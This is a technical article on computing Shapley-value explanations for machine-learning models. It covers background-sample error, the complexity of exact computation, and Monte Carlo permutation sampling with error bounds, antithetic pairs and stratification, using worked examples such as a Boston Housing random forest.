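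Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, judged Shapley values impractical for monitoring real systems because they are unstable, slow to compute and require training data. In a bootstrap analysis of the same housing data, the three largest Shapley scores varied by 35.3% relative to the mean, which is more damaging than similar variation in small scores. By the square-root law, reducing that variation to 10% would take about 12.5 times as many rows.

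How serious this obstacle is depends on the size of the bootstrap samples. Idé and colleagues do not give it, having left the analysis out for lack of space. If they drew small samples, using all of the roughly 400 training rows would have removed much of the variation. If each sample was as large as the training set, the 35.3% measures how far the scores would move with a different training set of the same size, and only collecting more data would help. The figure shows that Shapley scores can be unstable on a small, noisy data set, but not how they behave in a monitoring system with months of logged inputs.

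### Picking representative rows

Random sampling wastes rows because it takes too many from some parts of the data and too few from others. Baniecki and colleagues propose to "compress then explain", which means first selecting a small set of rows that represents the data well, then using it as the background.

Baniecki and colleagues select the rows with kernel thinning, an algorithm designed to choose a subset whose averages stay close to those of the full data for a broad class of smooth functions. The largest gap between the two sets of averages is called the maximum mean discrepancy. They prove that the error in v(S) is at most a constant times an estimate of this discrepancy, so a subset with a small discrepancy also limits the error in the scores. The selection uses only the inputs, not labels or predictions, so the same subset can be the background for every explanation and every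 model trained on the same variables.

They measured the gain by explaining neural networks on five data sets, treating the scores from the full validation set as the truth. They compared compressed and random backgrounds of equal size, repeating each comparison 33 times. Compression lowered the average error by 20–45% and made the estimates about 50% more stable. On HELOC, a data set of applicants for home equity lines of credit, KernelSHAP's error fell by 39%.

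By the square-root law, a random sample would need 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many rows to lower its error by 40%, but only 1.6 times as many to lower it by 20%. This fits the two- to threefold reduction in model evaluations that Baniecki and colleagues report across their experiments. Selection reduced 20,000 rows to 128 in less than a second, whereas KernelSHAP needed 30 minutes to explain about 9,000 inputs with a background of that size.

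Hwang and colleagues found a smaller benefit for rankings. On the data for 9,000 borrowers, the most important variable differed in 43% of comparisons without compression and 32% with it. On two smaller data sets, it differed in less than 6% of comparisons without compression and slightly more with it.

Their results also show that k-means clustering, a common shortcut that replaces the data with cluster centres, can change which variables rank highest. For a decision tree on the same borrowers, the top three variables under k-means differed from those under the full background in 89% of comparisons, against 16% with compression and 6% with random rows. The scores still look stable because the centres hardly change between runs. Each centre has the same weakness as an average baseline, since a nonlinear model's prediction at the centre can differ from its average prediction over the rows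 the centre replaces. Compression avoids this by keeping real rows, but a compressed log still has all the gaps of the original.

### Measuring the error on fresh samples

A practitioner can measure the background error by drawing several independent backgrounds of the same size and recomputing the scores for a few typical inputs. The standard deviation of a variable's score across these runs estimates its standard error, and the square-root law gives the number of rows required. If the standard deviation is 0.02 with 100 rows and the target is 0.005, the background needs 16 times as many rows, or 1,600. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about 35%. Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a pilot run with 100 rows, since computing time is proportional to the number of rows.

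When every run uses the same coalitions, the average of five scores from 100 background rows each equals the score from all 500 rows, so the repeated runs still contribute to the final estimate. An analyst can also get the standard error from a single run, with no extra predictions, by keeping the predictions for each row separate. Each row then has its own score, and the standard error is the standard deviation of these scores divided by √B, where B is the number of background rows.

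Both methods require the coalitions to stay fixed. Otherwise, the result mixes error from sampling the background data with error from sampling the coalitions. Hwang and colleagues ran a test with 16 variables in which KernelSHAP sampled 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions, but they could not fix the choice of coalitions through the software's random seed. Even when every run used the full training set as background, the top three variables differed in about 9–13% of comparisons for the two neural networks.

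For users who act on rankings, the spread of ranks matters more than the standard error. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant to whom a model gave a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the amount of credit ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and the number of existing credits from second to eleventh. No variable ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs, whereas three variables did for the median applicant in the same data. A few reruns can therefore expose an unstable explanation. Passing the four-of-five rule does not show that an explanation is safe to act on, because Hwang and colleagues offer the rule as an illustration and have not validated it as a safety threshold.

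This test cannot detect an unrepresentative source, because fresh samples from one log all share its gaps. To detect one, the analyst can compute scores with backgrounds from different months and see whether they differ by more than their standard errors. A quicker check is to compare the average prediction over the background with the average over all the available data, which takes only one prediction per row. By the efficiency property of Shapley values, the difference between the two averages equals the error in the sum of the scores. Errors in individual scores can still cancel in that sum, so matching averages do not prove that the background is sound.

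## How fast does the cost of exact computation grow with the number of variables?

Exact computation requires the values of all 2^M coalitions of the M variables, because each variable is either in a coalition or out of it. Each extra variable therefore doubles the work. A smaller background dataset reduces the computation needed for each coalition but doesn't change the number of coalitions.

The table assumes 100 background rows and a model that makes 10,000 predictions a second.

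| M | Coalitions | Predictions per input | Time for one input | Time for 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 13 | 8,192 | 819,200 | 82 seconds | 23 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 105 million | 2.9 hours | 121 days |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 107 billion | 124 days | 340 years |

Faster hardware raises the limit only slightly, since a thousandfold speed-up allows ten more variables. Cutting the background from 100 rows to one allows fewer than seven more. The Shapley value can also be written as an average over orderings of the variables, which requires no additional coalition values. Thirteen variables have about 6.2 billion orderings, but these involve only the same 8,192 coalitions.

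### The hour-long run on Boston Housing

Idé and colleagues listed "prohibitive computational cost" among their reasons for ruling out Shapley values in monitoring. They measured that cost on Boston Housing, training a random forest on 405 of the 506 districts and computing exact Shapley scores for the two most anomalous of the 101 held-out districts. With 13 variables, they evaluated 53,248 "combinations" for each district, using the training data as background. This took about an hour per district on a laptop, while their own method, likelihood compensation, took several seconds.

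The figure of 53,248 is the number of marginal contributions, since each of the 13 variables can join any of the 2^12 = 4,096 coalitions of the others. Each contribution is the difference between two coalition values, so computing every one from scratch takes 106,496 coalition evaluations. But there are only 8,192 distinct coalitions. Each coalition's value is used in 13 marginal contributions, one per variable, because every variable either belongs to the coalition or could join it. A program that stores each value when it first computes it needs a thirteenth of the evaluations, and the stored values fill only 64 kilobytes.

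Idé and colleagues do not report how many predictions the run took or whether their program stored coalition values. The following figures are therefore estimates that assume all 405 training rows served as background and the program stored no coalition values.

| Procedure | Coalition evaluations | Predictions | Time at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every marginal contribution from scratch | 106,496 | 43.1 million | 1 hour |
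| Each coalition value stored | 8,192 | 3.3 million | 4.6 minutes |

On these assumptions, the laptop made about 12,000 predictions a second. With 100 background rows instead of 405, the same exact enumeration would take a little over a minute but introduce some background error. If the program instead stored the values, it made only about 920 predictions a second, and running the model on many rows at a time would probably have saved much of the hour.

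Either way, the hour was spent on exhaustive enumeration. It doesn't show how long it takes to sample coalitions, as most users do when they have more than a handful of variables. The comparison with likelihood compensation is also uneven, because it sets an hour for an exact method against several seconds for an approximate one. Likelihood compensation searches for a correction to the input that would bring the prediction closer to the measured outcome, and at each step it estimates the model's slope from 1,000 predictions at random points nearby.

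### Could an exact algorithm skip some coalitions?

If the model is a black box, an exact algorithm must evaluate all 2^n coalitions of its n variables. An algorithm that skipped some coalition S would return the same scores for two value functions that differ only at S, although the correct scores differ, because every coalition has a positive weight in the Shapley formula. *Adalina* (2026), a paper on approximating Shapley values, calls this exponential number of evaluations the major hurdle to their use.

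Exact computation requires every coalition, but the error from skipping one may be tiny. With 13 variables, a coalition of six has a weight of 6! × 6!/13!, or 1/12,012, in the score of any variable outside it, so an error of 1 in the coalition's value would change that score by less than 0.0001.

An algorithm that can inspect the model may avoid this enumeration, as happens with linear models. Complexity theorists have studied which other models allow a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as M³, instead of like 2^M.

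### Why exact scores are as hard as counting

Many of the negative results concern #P (pronounced "sharp P"), a class of problems that involve counting solutions, such as counting the ways to set the variables of a logical formula so that it is true. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in #P in polynomial time. NP-hardness is the corresponding notion for problems that involve only deciding whether a solution exists. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard or NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

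Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, connect Shapley scores to counting through the efficiency axiom. Take a model that accepts (1) or rejects (0) inputs made up of M yes/no variables, and let all 2^M inputs be equally likely as background. The average prediction is then the share of inputs that the model accepts. Since the scores sum to the prediction minus this average,

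number of accepted inputs = 2^M × (prediction − sum of the scores)

In the earlier example of 1 OR 1, the prediction is 1 and each variable scores 1/8, so the solution count is 4 × (1 − 1/4) = 3. This is correct because OR is false for only one of the four possible combinations of values. An algorithm that computed exact scores quickly for every logical formula could therefore also count solutions quickly, and counting them is #P-hard.

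Exact attribution is at least as hard as computing the model's average prediction. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that it is essentially no harder when the variables are independent. The marginal and conditional value functions are then the same, so the result covers both.

Their proof replaces the 2^M coalitions with a modest number of averages. To score one variable, group the coalitions of the other n = M − 1 variables by size. The Shapley weight depends only on size, so it is enough to know V_k, the sum of v over all coalitions of k variables, once with the scored variable known and once with it absent. Now let each of the n variables independently keep its actual value with probability z/(1 + z), for some positive number z, and otherwise take a random value from its own distribution. A given coalition of size k then arises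 with probability z^k/(1 + z)^n, and the model's average output is

E(z) = (V₀ + zV₁ + z²V₂ + … + zⁿVₙ) / (1 + z)ⁿ

The variables are still independent under this scheme, so E(z) is an ordinary average prediction with altered probabilities. Computing it for M different values of z gives M linear equations, which determine the M unknown sums V₀ to Vₙ. For 13 variables, each score requires 26 average predictions. These averages must be exact, and computing an exact average for a black box would require evaluating it on every possible input.

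Whether the trick helps therefore depends on how easy it is to average the model's output. Averages are easy for linear regression, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. They are also easy for decision trees, where an algorithm can add up the leaf values, each weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf, and for ensembles that sum trees. For these models, exact scores can be computed in polynomial time.

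Exact Shapley values are hard to compute even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use. The model passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The average probability depends on the whole distribution of the sum, and Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing it is #P-hard even when every variable is a fair coin toss. Their proof starts from the problem of counting the ways to divide a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. Neural networks with sigmoid activations are hard for the same reason, since each of their neurons is a logistic regression. For logistic regression, an analyst can avoid the problem by explaining the log-odds instead of the probability, because the log-odds are the weighted sum itself.

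### How the answer depends on the data and the value function

When variables are dependent, the choice between marginal and conditional values affects computation as well as interpretation. For the model that returns x1, marginal scores are easy to compute because every variable except x1 receives zero. Under the conditional value function, the background rows that match the input change from one coalition to the next. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that summing over all these coalitions is #P-hard even for such simple models, even though a single pass over the rows gives the average prediction of any model. The equivalence between attribution and averaging therefore no longer holds when variables are dependent.

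*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the value functions. The table combines its results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under standard assumptions.

| Model | Independent variables | Fixed baseline | Marginal, from data rows | Conditional, from data rows |
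|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles for regression | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that classify by vote | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid activations | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The random forest in the Boston Housing run belongs to the first group. Someone with access to its trees could have used an algorithm such as TreeSHAP to compute exact marginal scores without enumerating coalitions. Idé and colleagues assumed that the user can only query the model, which rules out such algorithms.

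For the first group, Marzouk and colleagues extend the polynomial-time result for marginal values from data rows to hidden Markov models, which are distributions where the variables form a sequence and depend on one another through an unobserved state.

The baseline column shows that exact scores remain hard to compute for neural networks even with a fixed baseline, which requires no averaging over background data. The proof uses a weighted vote, in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if it reaches a quota. Deciding whether a given player's votes ever change the outcome is known to be hard. A neural network can compute the outcome of such a vote, and the player's Shapley value is positive exactly when their votes change the outcome for some coalition.

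The cost of exact computation for a tree ensemble depends on how the ensemble combines its trees. If it adds or averages their outputs, additivity lets an algorithm score each tree separately and sum the results. Additivity no longer applies if the ensemble takes a majority vote, because the vote imposes a threshold on the total. Marzouk and colleagues prove that this case is hard by encoding a logical formula with m conditions as m small trees, one per condition, plus m − 1 trees that always vote no. The ensemble then votes yes only if the input satisfies every condition, so deciding whether an added variable has a positive score means deciding whether the formula has a solution.

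The same contrast appears in generalised additive models, which many practitioners choose because they are easy to interpret. Such a model adds up a separate function of each variable, f = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + β_M f_M(x_M). In a regression with independent variables, the score of variable i is βᵢ times the difference between fᵢ(xᵢ) and its average. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, show that computing this score takes polynomial time if each variable has a short list of possible values, or if each function is a spline, a smooth curve whose polynomial pieces can be integrated. If the functions are neural networks or boosted trees and the variables have a very large or continuous range, even the average of one function can be #P-hard to compute. For classification, where the model applies a threshold to the sum, computing exact scores is #P-hard in every case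 they consider.

They also identify two ways around the difficulty. One is to sort continuous inputs into a few bins, which makes the averages easy to compute in regression. The other, for classifiers whose inputs take only a few values, is to round the model's weights. With 30 yes/no variables and whole-number weights from 0 to 100, for example, the weighted sum can take at most 3,001 values. An algorithm can track how likely each total is as it adds variables one at a time, instead of going through a billion inputs one by one. Rounding changes the model, however, so the scores are exact only for the rounded version.

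The shape of a neural network can matter as much as its size. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Exact marginal scores are already hard to compute with one hidden layer, so making a network shallow does not help. If the width is fixed, however, the time is polynomial in the number of variables and layers. The running time in their proof contains the factor R^W, where W is the width and R measures how many active inputs a neuron needs before it switches on. With R = 10, widening the layers from 5 neurons to 20 multiplies that factor by 10^15, so the result is of little use for networks of ordinary width.

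### What hardness does not rule out

Hardness results describe how the computation needed for the hardest cases in a class grows as M increases without limit. They do not imply that a particular model with 13 variables is slow to explain, and a hard class can contain many easy members. For instance, the output of a logistic regression with equal weights on 0/1 variables depends only on how many variables equal 1, so its average is easy to compute.

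The results above also concern exact scores. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of approximation. An additive approximation comes within a fixed distance ε of the true score, such as 0.01, while a multiplicative one comes within a fixed percentage of it. Averaging over random orders gives an additive guarantee even where exact computation is intractable. The number of orders needed for one score grows as log(1/δ)/ε², where δ is the accepted probability of an error larger than ε, and M does not appear in this expression.

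For v within fixed bounds, *Adalina* gives the corresponding rate for approximating all the scores together as (M/ε²) × log(M/δ) coalition evaluations, up to a constant factor. For δ = 0.05, going from 10 variables to 30 multiplies this number by less than four, but multiplies 2^M by about a million. These rates assume that one can evaluate v, which for conditional values still requires an estimated distribution.

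Multiplicative approximation is far harder. Arenas and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee it for simple logical formulas, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. They add a new variable x to a formula φ to make "φ or x", and consider the score of x for an input in which x is true. This score is zero if φ is always true and positive otherwise. An estimate within, say, 50% of the true score is therefore zero exactly when φ is always true, so anyone who could compute it could also determine whether φ is always true, which is itself a hard problem.

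The scores that cause this trouble can be too small to matter. Suppose φ has 30 yes/no variables and is false only when all of them are 0, and the input being explained has every variable equal to 1. With all inputs equally likely, x makes a difference only when it joins the empty coalition, and its score is 1/(31 × 2^31), or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Estimating this score as zero gives an additive error that is negligible for any practical purpose, but a relative error of 100%. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) draws the same conclusion for black-box value functions, where telling a zero score from a tiny one can require enumerating the coalitions. It therefore aims to guarantee how well the estimated scores fit the regression that defines Shapley values.

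Ranking variables is a more practical concern. Arenas and colleagues also prove that, for some logical formulas, no efficient algorithm can reliably decide which of two variables has the higher score. The difficulty is again that the scores may be extremely close. If each estimate is within ε of the true score, we can be sure of the order of two variables only when their estimates differ by more than 2ε.

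## How many samples does Monte Carlo need as variables are added?

Permutation sampling evaluates only the coalitions that arise along K randomly drawn orders of the variables. For a fixed accuracy, K grows with the logarithm of M, so the number of predictions grows only slightly faster than M. To explain one input:

1. Draw a random order of the M variables and a random background row.
2. Run the model on the background row.
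3. Switch the variables one at a time, in that order, from the row's values to the input's actual values, running the model after each switch.
4. Record each change in the prediction as one observation for the variable just switched.
5. Repeat for K orders and average each variable's observations.

For the three-variable model 2·x1 + x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), one draw might give the order x3, x1, x2 and the row (0, 0, 0). Changing the variables from 0 to 1 in that order gives the inputs (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), with predictions 0, 0, 2 and 3. The observations are the differences between successive predictions, which are 0 for x3, 2 for x1 and 1 for x2.

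The estimate is unbiased for any K, meaning that its expected value is the exact Shapley value for the background data. For a fixed order, Pᵢ is the set of variables that precede variable i. By the definition of v, the average prediction over all B equally likely rows is v(Pᵢ) just before the switch and v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) just after it, so the expected change is v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ). The average of this difference over all M! equally likely orders is φᵢ. Each observation therefore has expected value φᵢ, and so does the average of K observations.

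### What does one order cost?

One ordering of the M variables takes M + 1 predictions and gives one observation for each variable, because every prediction between the first and last is both the result of one switch and the starting point for the next. K orderings take K(M + 1) predictions.

Running every background row at every step would multiply the number of predictions per order by B, the number of rows. With 13 variables and 100 rows, one order would take 1,400 predictions instead of 14. The extra predictions remove the noise from drawing a row, but they are usually better used to sample more orders. For x2, drawing a row as well as an order triples the variance, from 0.0625 to 0.1875. If that ratio held for larger backgrounds, drawing one row per order would give a smaller error for the same number of predictions whenever B exceeded three.

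Scores estimated from single rows can fail to add up to the efficiency total for the whole background. The analyst can compute that total with B further predictions and divide the difference equally among the variables. Chen and colleagues note that this adjustment brings the estimates closer to the true scores overall without adding bias.

In 1960, Mann and Shapley used random orders to study the US electoral college. *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2009) developed the approach for cooperative games in general. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Maleki and colleagues with adding error bounds for finite samples in 2013.

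Estimating each variable separately, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in 2010, takes 2M predictions to get one sample for each variable, nearly twice as many as going through one whole order of the variables, but it lets the analyst sample some variables more than others. In their 2013 follow-up, they estimated each variable's variance during the run and gave the next draw to the variable whose expected error it would reduce most. This adaptive sampling improved accuracy much more than their other refinement, which replaced random draws with an evenly spread sequence.

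Suppose the observations of q variables all have the same variance, and those of the other variables never change. With N predictions, whole orders give every variable N/(M + 1) observations, while separate sampling can give N/(2q) to each of the q variables that vary. Separate sampling is then more accurate if fewer than about half the variables vary. Benchmarks by Chen and colleagues fit this pattern. Adaptive, variable-by-variable methods converged fastest on a data set with 280 variables, but not on those with 10 or 79. When the researchers added 100 irrelevant variables to the smallest data set, the adaptive methods were affected least.

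### From Hoeffding's inequality to a sample size

Suppose that each variable's observations all lie in an interval of width r. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of K independent, bounded observations is likely to fall from its expected value:

P(|estimate − φᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Kε²/r²)

The probability that at least one of the M estimates misses by ε or more is no greater than the sum of the M separate probabilities. This step, the union bound, is valid even though the variables share the same orders. The sum is at most 2M exp(−2Kε²/r²). Requiring it to be no larger than δ and solving for K gives

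K ≥ (r²/2ε²) × ln(2M/δ)

*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) proves the bound in this form for marginal contributions computed exactly. The bound also holds when each draw uses a random row, provided that r covers the changes in single predictions, which can vary more than the changes in v.

Limiting the error in every score to at most 5% of r, with 95% probability, means setting ε = 0.05r and δ = 0.05. The first factor is then 200, so 13 variables need 200 × ln 520, or 1,251 orders. The table compares the resulting number of predictions with the number needed for exact enumeration over 100 background rows.

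| M | Orders K | Predictions, K(M + 1) | Predictions for exact enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,199 | 13,189 | 102,400 |
| 13 | 1,251 | 17,514 | 819,200 |
| 20 | 1,337 | 28,077 | 105 million |
| 30 | 1,419 | 43,989 | 107 billion |
| 100 | 1,659 | 167,559 | 1.3 × 10³² |

Going from 13 variables to 100 raises the number of orders needed by only a third. The number of predictions rises about 9.6-fold, mainly because each order contains more variables.

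Running time can grow faster than the number of samples, since a model with more variables often takes longer to make each prediction. If the time per prediction is proportional to the number of variables, M, the total grows slightly faster than M². In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 experiments, most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop, but one for a boosted naive Bayes model with 279 variables took over an hour.

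Even when the number of predictions grows almost linearly with the number of variables, raw signals can take a long time to explain. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes permutation sampling as slow for fault diagnosis from vibration samples, which often contain several thousand readings. With 5,000 variables, the bound gives 2,442 orders and 12.2 million predictions, which take about 20 minutes at 10,000 predictions a second. The paper suggests treating adjacent readings as one patch, which would also make permutation sampling faster. Patches of 50 readings reduce 5,000 variables to 100 and the time to 17 seconds, but the scores no longer distinguish readings within a patch.

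With few variables, sampling may not be worthwhile. *Confounder Analysis in Measuring Representation in Product Funnels* (2022) suggests sampling for more than about six variables. With a fixed baseline, however, exact enumeration for up to 14 variables takes fewer predictions than the bound requires.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An error of 0.05r can be large. If the model predicts a probability, adding a variable can change it by anywhere from −1 to 1, so r can be as large as 2 and the error is only guaranteed to be within 0.1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 for 13 variables would take about 125,000 orders, or 1.75 million predictions, more than twice as many as exact enumeration needs with 100 background rows.

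The number of orders needed also depends on how error is measured. The bound limits the largest error in any single score. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), which scores training examples instead of variables, bounds the square root of the summed squared errors. Its guarantee requires M times as many orders for the same ε, so the total number of predictions grows slightly faster than M².

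Both guarantees allow for the worst possible spread of observations, but the spread in real models is usually much smaller. The variance of an average of K observations is σᵢ²/K, where σᵢ² is the variance of one observation. When a model predicts a probability, σᵢ² is 1 in the worst case, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that a variable then needs about 65,000 observations for 99% confidence that the error is below 0.01. They also measured the variances for eight types of model on 23 data sets. On an oncology data set with 13 variables, the average variance was 0.08 for the model that was hardest to explain. With 1,251 orders, a variable with that variance has a standard error of √(0.08/1,251), or about 0.008, whereas the Hoeffding bound guarantees only an error within 0.1.

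In their measurements, the variances of all the variables for the hardest model on each data set summed to between 0.14 and 1.62, with no clear tendency to rise with the number of variables, M. The sum was 0.40 for a data set with four variables and 0.28 for the one with 279. The expected total squared error is this sum divided by the number of orders sampled, K, so the number of orders needed to keep that error constant did not systematically increase with M. But when a prediction depends on hundreds of variables, the individual scores are often smaller, so the same absolute error can hide more of them.

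When variables don't interact, each variable's contribution is the same in every order, so the choice of orders adds no variance. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, left purely linear models out of their tests because one order, averaged over the background, gives the exact scores. At the other extreme, the predictions that needed the most samples in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's tests came from a neural network trained on an artificial problem where the answer is yes only if exactly two of six variables equal 1. Models that had learned little or nothing needed few samples.

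Interactions also make variables harder to rank than one would expect from their separate errors. In the three-variable example, x2 and x3 have equal scores, but whichever is added later receives their whole joint effect. With both background rows averaged, one of them is therefore 0.5 ahead of the other in every order. This difference has a variance of 0.25 across orders, twice what it would be if the two errors were independent. To judge whether one variable outranks another, an analyst should record the difference between them in each order and compute the standard error from those differences.

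Sampling every variable equally wastes samples if only the leading variables matter. In *Approximating the Shapley Value and Shapley Interactions*, Kolpaczki (2025) separates the task of finding the top k variables from that of estimating every score precisely, and adapts online learning methods to find the top k. A variable far below the cut-off needs only enough samples to rule it out.

### Error bars and stopping rules

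The observations themselves show how accurate the estimate is. If sᵢ is the standard deviation of variable i's observations, an approximate 95% interval for its score is

estimate ± 1.96 × sᵢ/√K

When each draw uses a new row as well as a new order, this interval accounts for the sampling error from both. Computing it requires no further predictions, and a program can update sᵢ after each order without storing earlier observations.

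An analyst can therefore decide when to stop by running a pilot of, say, 100 orders, finding the variable with the largest sᵢ, and continuing until its interval is narrow enough. If the largest sᵢ is 0.2 and the target is ±0.02, this takes (1.96 × 0.2/0.02)², or about 385, orders. With 13 variables that is 5,390 predictions, less than a third of the number in the table.

If each of 13 variables has its own 95% interval, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value could be as high as 65%. Increasing the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.89 lowers that limit to about 5% and raises the requirement in the example from 385 orders to about 835. For 100 variables, the multiplier is 3.48. The logarithm in Hoeffding's bound also accounts for the wider margins needed as variables are added.

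Variance-based rules can also stop too early. Suppose a variable affects the prediction only in combination with a rare alarm, which appears in one draw out of 1,000. There is a 90% chance that a pilot of 100 orders will miss the alarm, in which case every observation will be zero and so will the error bar. Hoeffding's bound avoids this problem because it does not use the observed variance, but it needs a reliable value for r. Setting a minimum number of orders offers some protection. So does continuing for a while after the interval first becomes narrow enough, because repeated checking makes sampling more likely to stop when sᵢ happens to be low.

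When M is small, the usual error bars can also be too wide. Jansma used 14 factors, such as carbon dioxide, methane and volcanic activity, to explain warming above 2°C in a simplified climate model. Each coalition took one simulation, and the program stored the result for reuse. With 10,000 random orders, it typically ran 15,956 of the 16,384 possible coalitions, yet the largest error in any score was about 0.25 degree-years, out of a total of 141. Running the other 428 coalitions and applying the exact formula would have removed the error. Aanes (2026) points out in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* that no sampling uncertainty remains once every coalition has been computed. A standard error based on independent draws does not fall to zero at that point.

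*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) also recommends storing coalition values, because random orders often revisit the same coalitions. Storing them saves little computation when each order uses a new background row, since the same coalition then usually produces a different input.

### Reversed orders and balanced positions

Antithetic sampling pairs each random order with its reverse, so if x2 arrives before x3 in one, it arrives after x3 in the other. In the three-variable example, with the row (0, 0, 0), x2 contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other. These contributions average 0.5, which is x2's exact score for that row.

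For any model with no interactions among three or more variables, averaging a variable's contributions over an order and its reverse gives its exact Shapley value for a given background row. In each order, variable i contributes an amount aᵢ of its own, plus an amount aᵢⱼ for each variable j that comes before it. Every other variable comes before i in exactly one of the two orders, so the average is aᵢ plus half the sum of the aᵢⱼ, which is the Shapley value for that row. The two orders share their first and last inputs, so the pair takes 2M predictions for M variables.

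More complex interactions leave some error, and reversal can even increase the variance. One example is a model that outputs 1 if at least two of its three yes/no inputs are 1, with an all-zeros baseline and the input (1, 1, 1). A variable changes the prediction only if it arrives second, and the second variable in any order is also second in the reverse. The reversed order therefore adds no information, and the variance is twice that of two independent orders. In general, according to Jansma, reversal reduces a variable's variance only if its contributions in the two orders are negatively correlated.

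Reversed pairs greatly reduced the error in the climate model. The largest error was typically 4.76 degree-years with 25 independent orders and 0.52 with 50 orders in reversed pairs, which took only 546 simulations. Doubling the number of orders without pairing them would reduce the error only to about 3.4. At 10,000 orders, reversed pairs were still about 6.5 times as accurate as independent orders, and independent sampling would need about 42 times as many orders to match them. For factors with scores below 5 degree-years, typical relative errors were about 14% with the 25 independent orders and no more than 2% with the 50 paired ones.

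Mitchell and colleagues tested antithetic sampling using boosted trees on six data sets with 8 to 107 variables. They repeated each estimate 25 times and compared the results with exact scores. Antithetic sampling was the most accurate of the five existing methods on every data set. A new method, which generates well-separated orders in groups of 2(M − 1) instead of pairs, was more accurate on all six once the sample was large enough. Another method, which picks each order to complement all the earlier ones, did well on two of the smaller data sets but was less accurate than antithetic sampling on the two largest. It also took up to 242 seconds to choose 1,000 orders of 200 variables.

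Stratified sampling instead controls how often each variable appears at each position. A variable is equally likely to arrive at any position, so its Shapley value is the plain average of its mean contributions at the M positions. In the three-variable example, averaged over both rows, x2 always contributes 0 when it arrives first and 0.5 when it arrives last, so its contribution varies only when it arrives second. Drawing equally from the three positions would reduce the variance to a third of its original value, and concentrating the draws on the second position could reduce it to close to a ninth.

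Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues allocate draws this way in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* and report gains of around 30% on average and over 80% at best. But M variables and M positions make M² groups. Mitchell and colleagues tested a version that needs at least 2M² samples, which is 338 for 13 variables and 22,898 for 107. They left it out of the comparison for their two largest data sets.

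Analysts can also stratify the background by using each row equally often instead of drawing rows at random. This removes the variance due to the rows alone and takes no additional predictions. For x2, it lowers the variance per order from 0.1875 to 0.125. The ordinary standard error formula still includes the removed variance, so analysts must instead estimate the standard error from repeated runs or from the variation among observations that share a row.

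### The housing problem in seconds

For the 13-variable Boston Housing model, the Hoeffding bound requires 17,514 predictions, and sampling would replace the hour-long enumeration by Idé and colleagues. The laptop's estimated speed is 12,000 predictions a second if the original program recomputed coalition values, or 920 if it stored them. Sampling would therefore take 1.5 or 19 seconds, which is comparable to the time for likelihood compensation.

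The guarantee is loose here too. House prices in the data range from $5,000 to $50,000, and a random forest cannot predict outside the range of its training outcomes. A variable can therefore change the prediction by up to $45,000 in either direction, so r can be as large as $90,000, and the estimate is guaranteed to be accurate only to within $4,500. The actual error is probably much smaller. For instance, if the changes in the prediction had a standard deviation of $3,000 for some variable, the standard error of its estimate after 1,251 orders would be about $85.

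A more careful design, which runs one order of the variables and its reverse for each of the 405 training rows, would take even less time. It needs 405 × 26 = 10,530 predictions, which take about 1 to 11 seconds at the same speeds. Every training row then counts equally, so the only sampling error comes from interactions among three or more variables.

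## How far do better estimators reduce the number of evaluations?

In permutation sampling, each coalition value affects the scores of at most two variables, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. Newer estimators fit a simple function, called a surrogate, to the sampled coalition values and compute the surrogate's Shapley values, so every coalition value is used for all M scores. On seven of the eight models in a 2026 benchmark, an estimator called OddSHAP had a squared error 9 to 81 times lower than permutation sampling with the same number of coalition evaluations. The reduction in predictions can be much smaller, because each evaluation takes one prediction for every background row.

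### Shapley values as a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, approximates v by an additive function, in which each variable adds the same amount to every coalition it joins. The full version chooses the amounts φᵢ that minimise

Σ over all S except the empty and full coalitions of w(|S|) × [ v(S) − v(no variables) − Σ of φᵢ over i in S ]²

w(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

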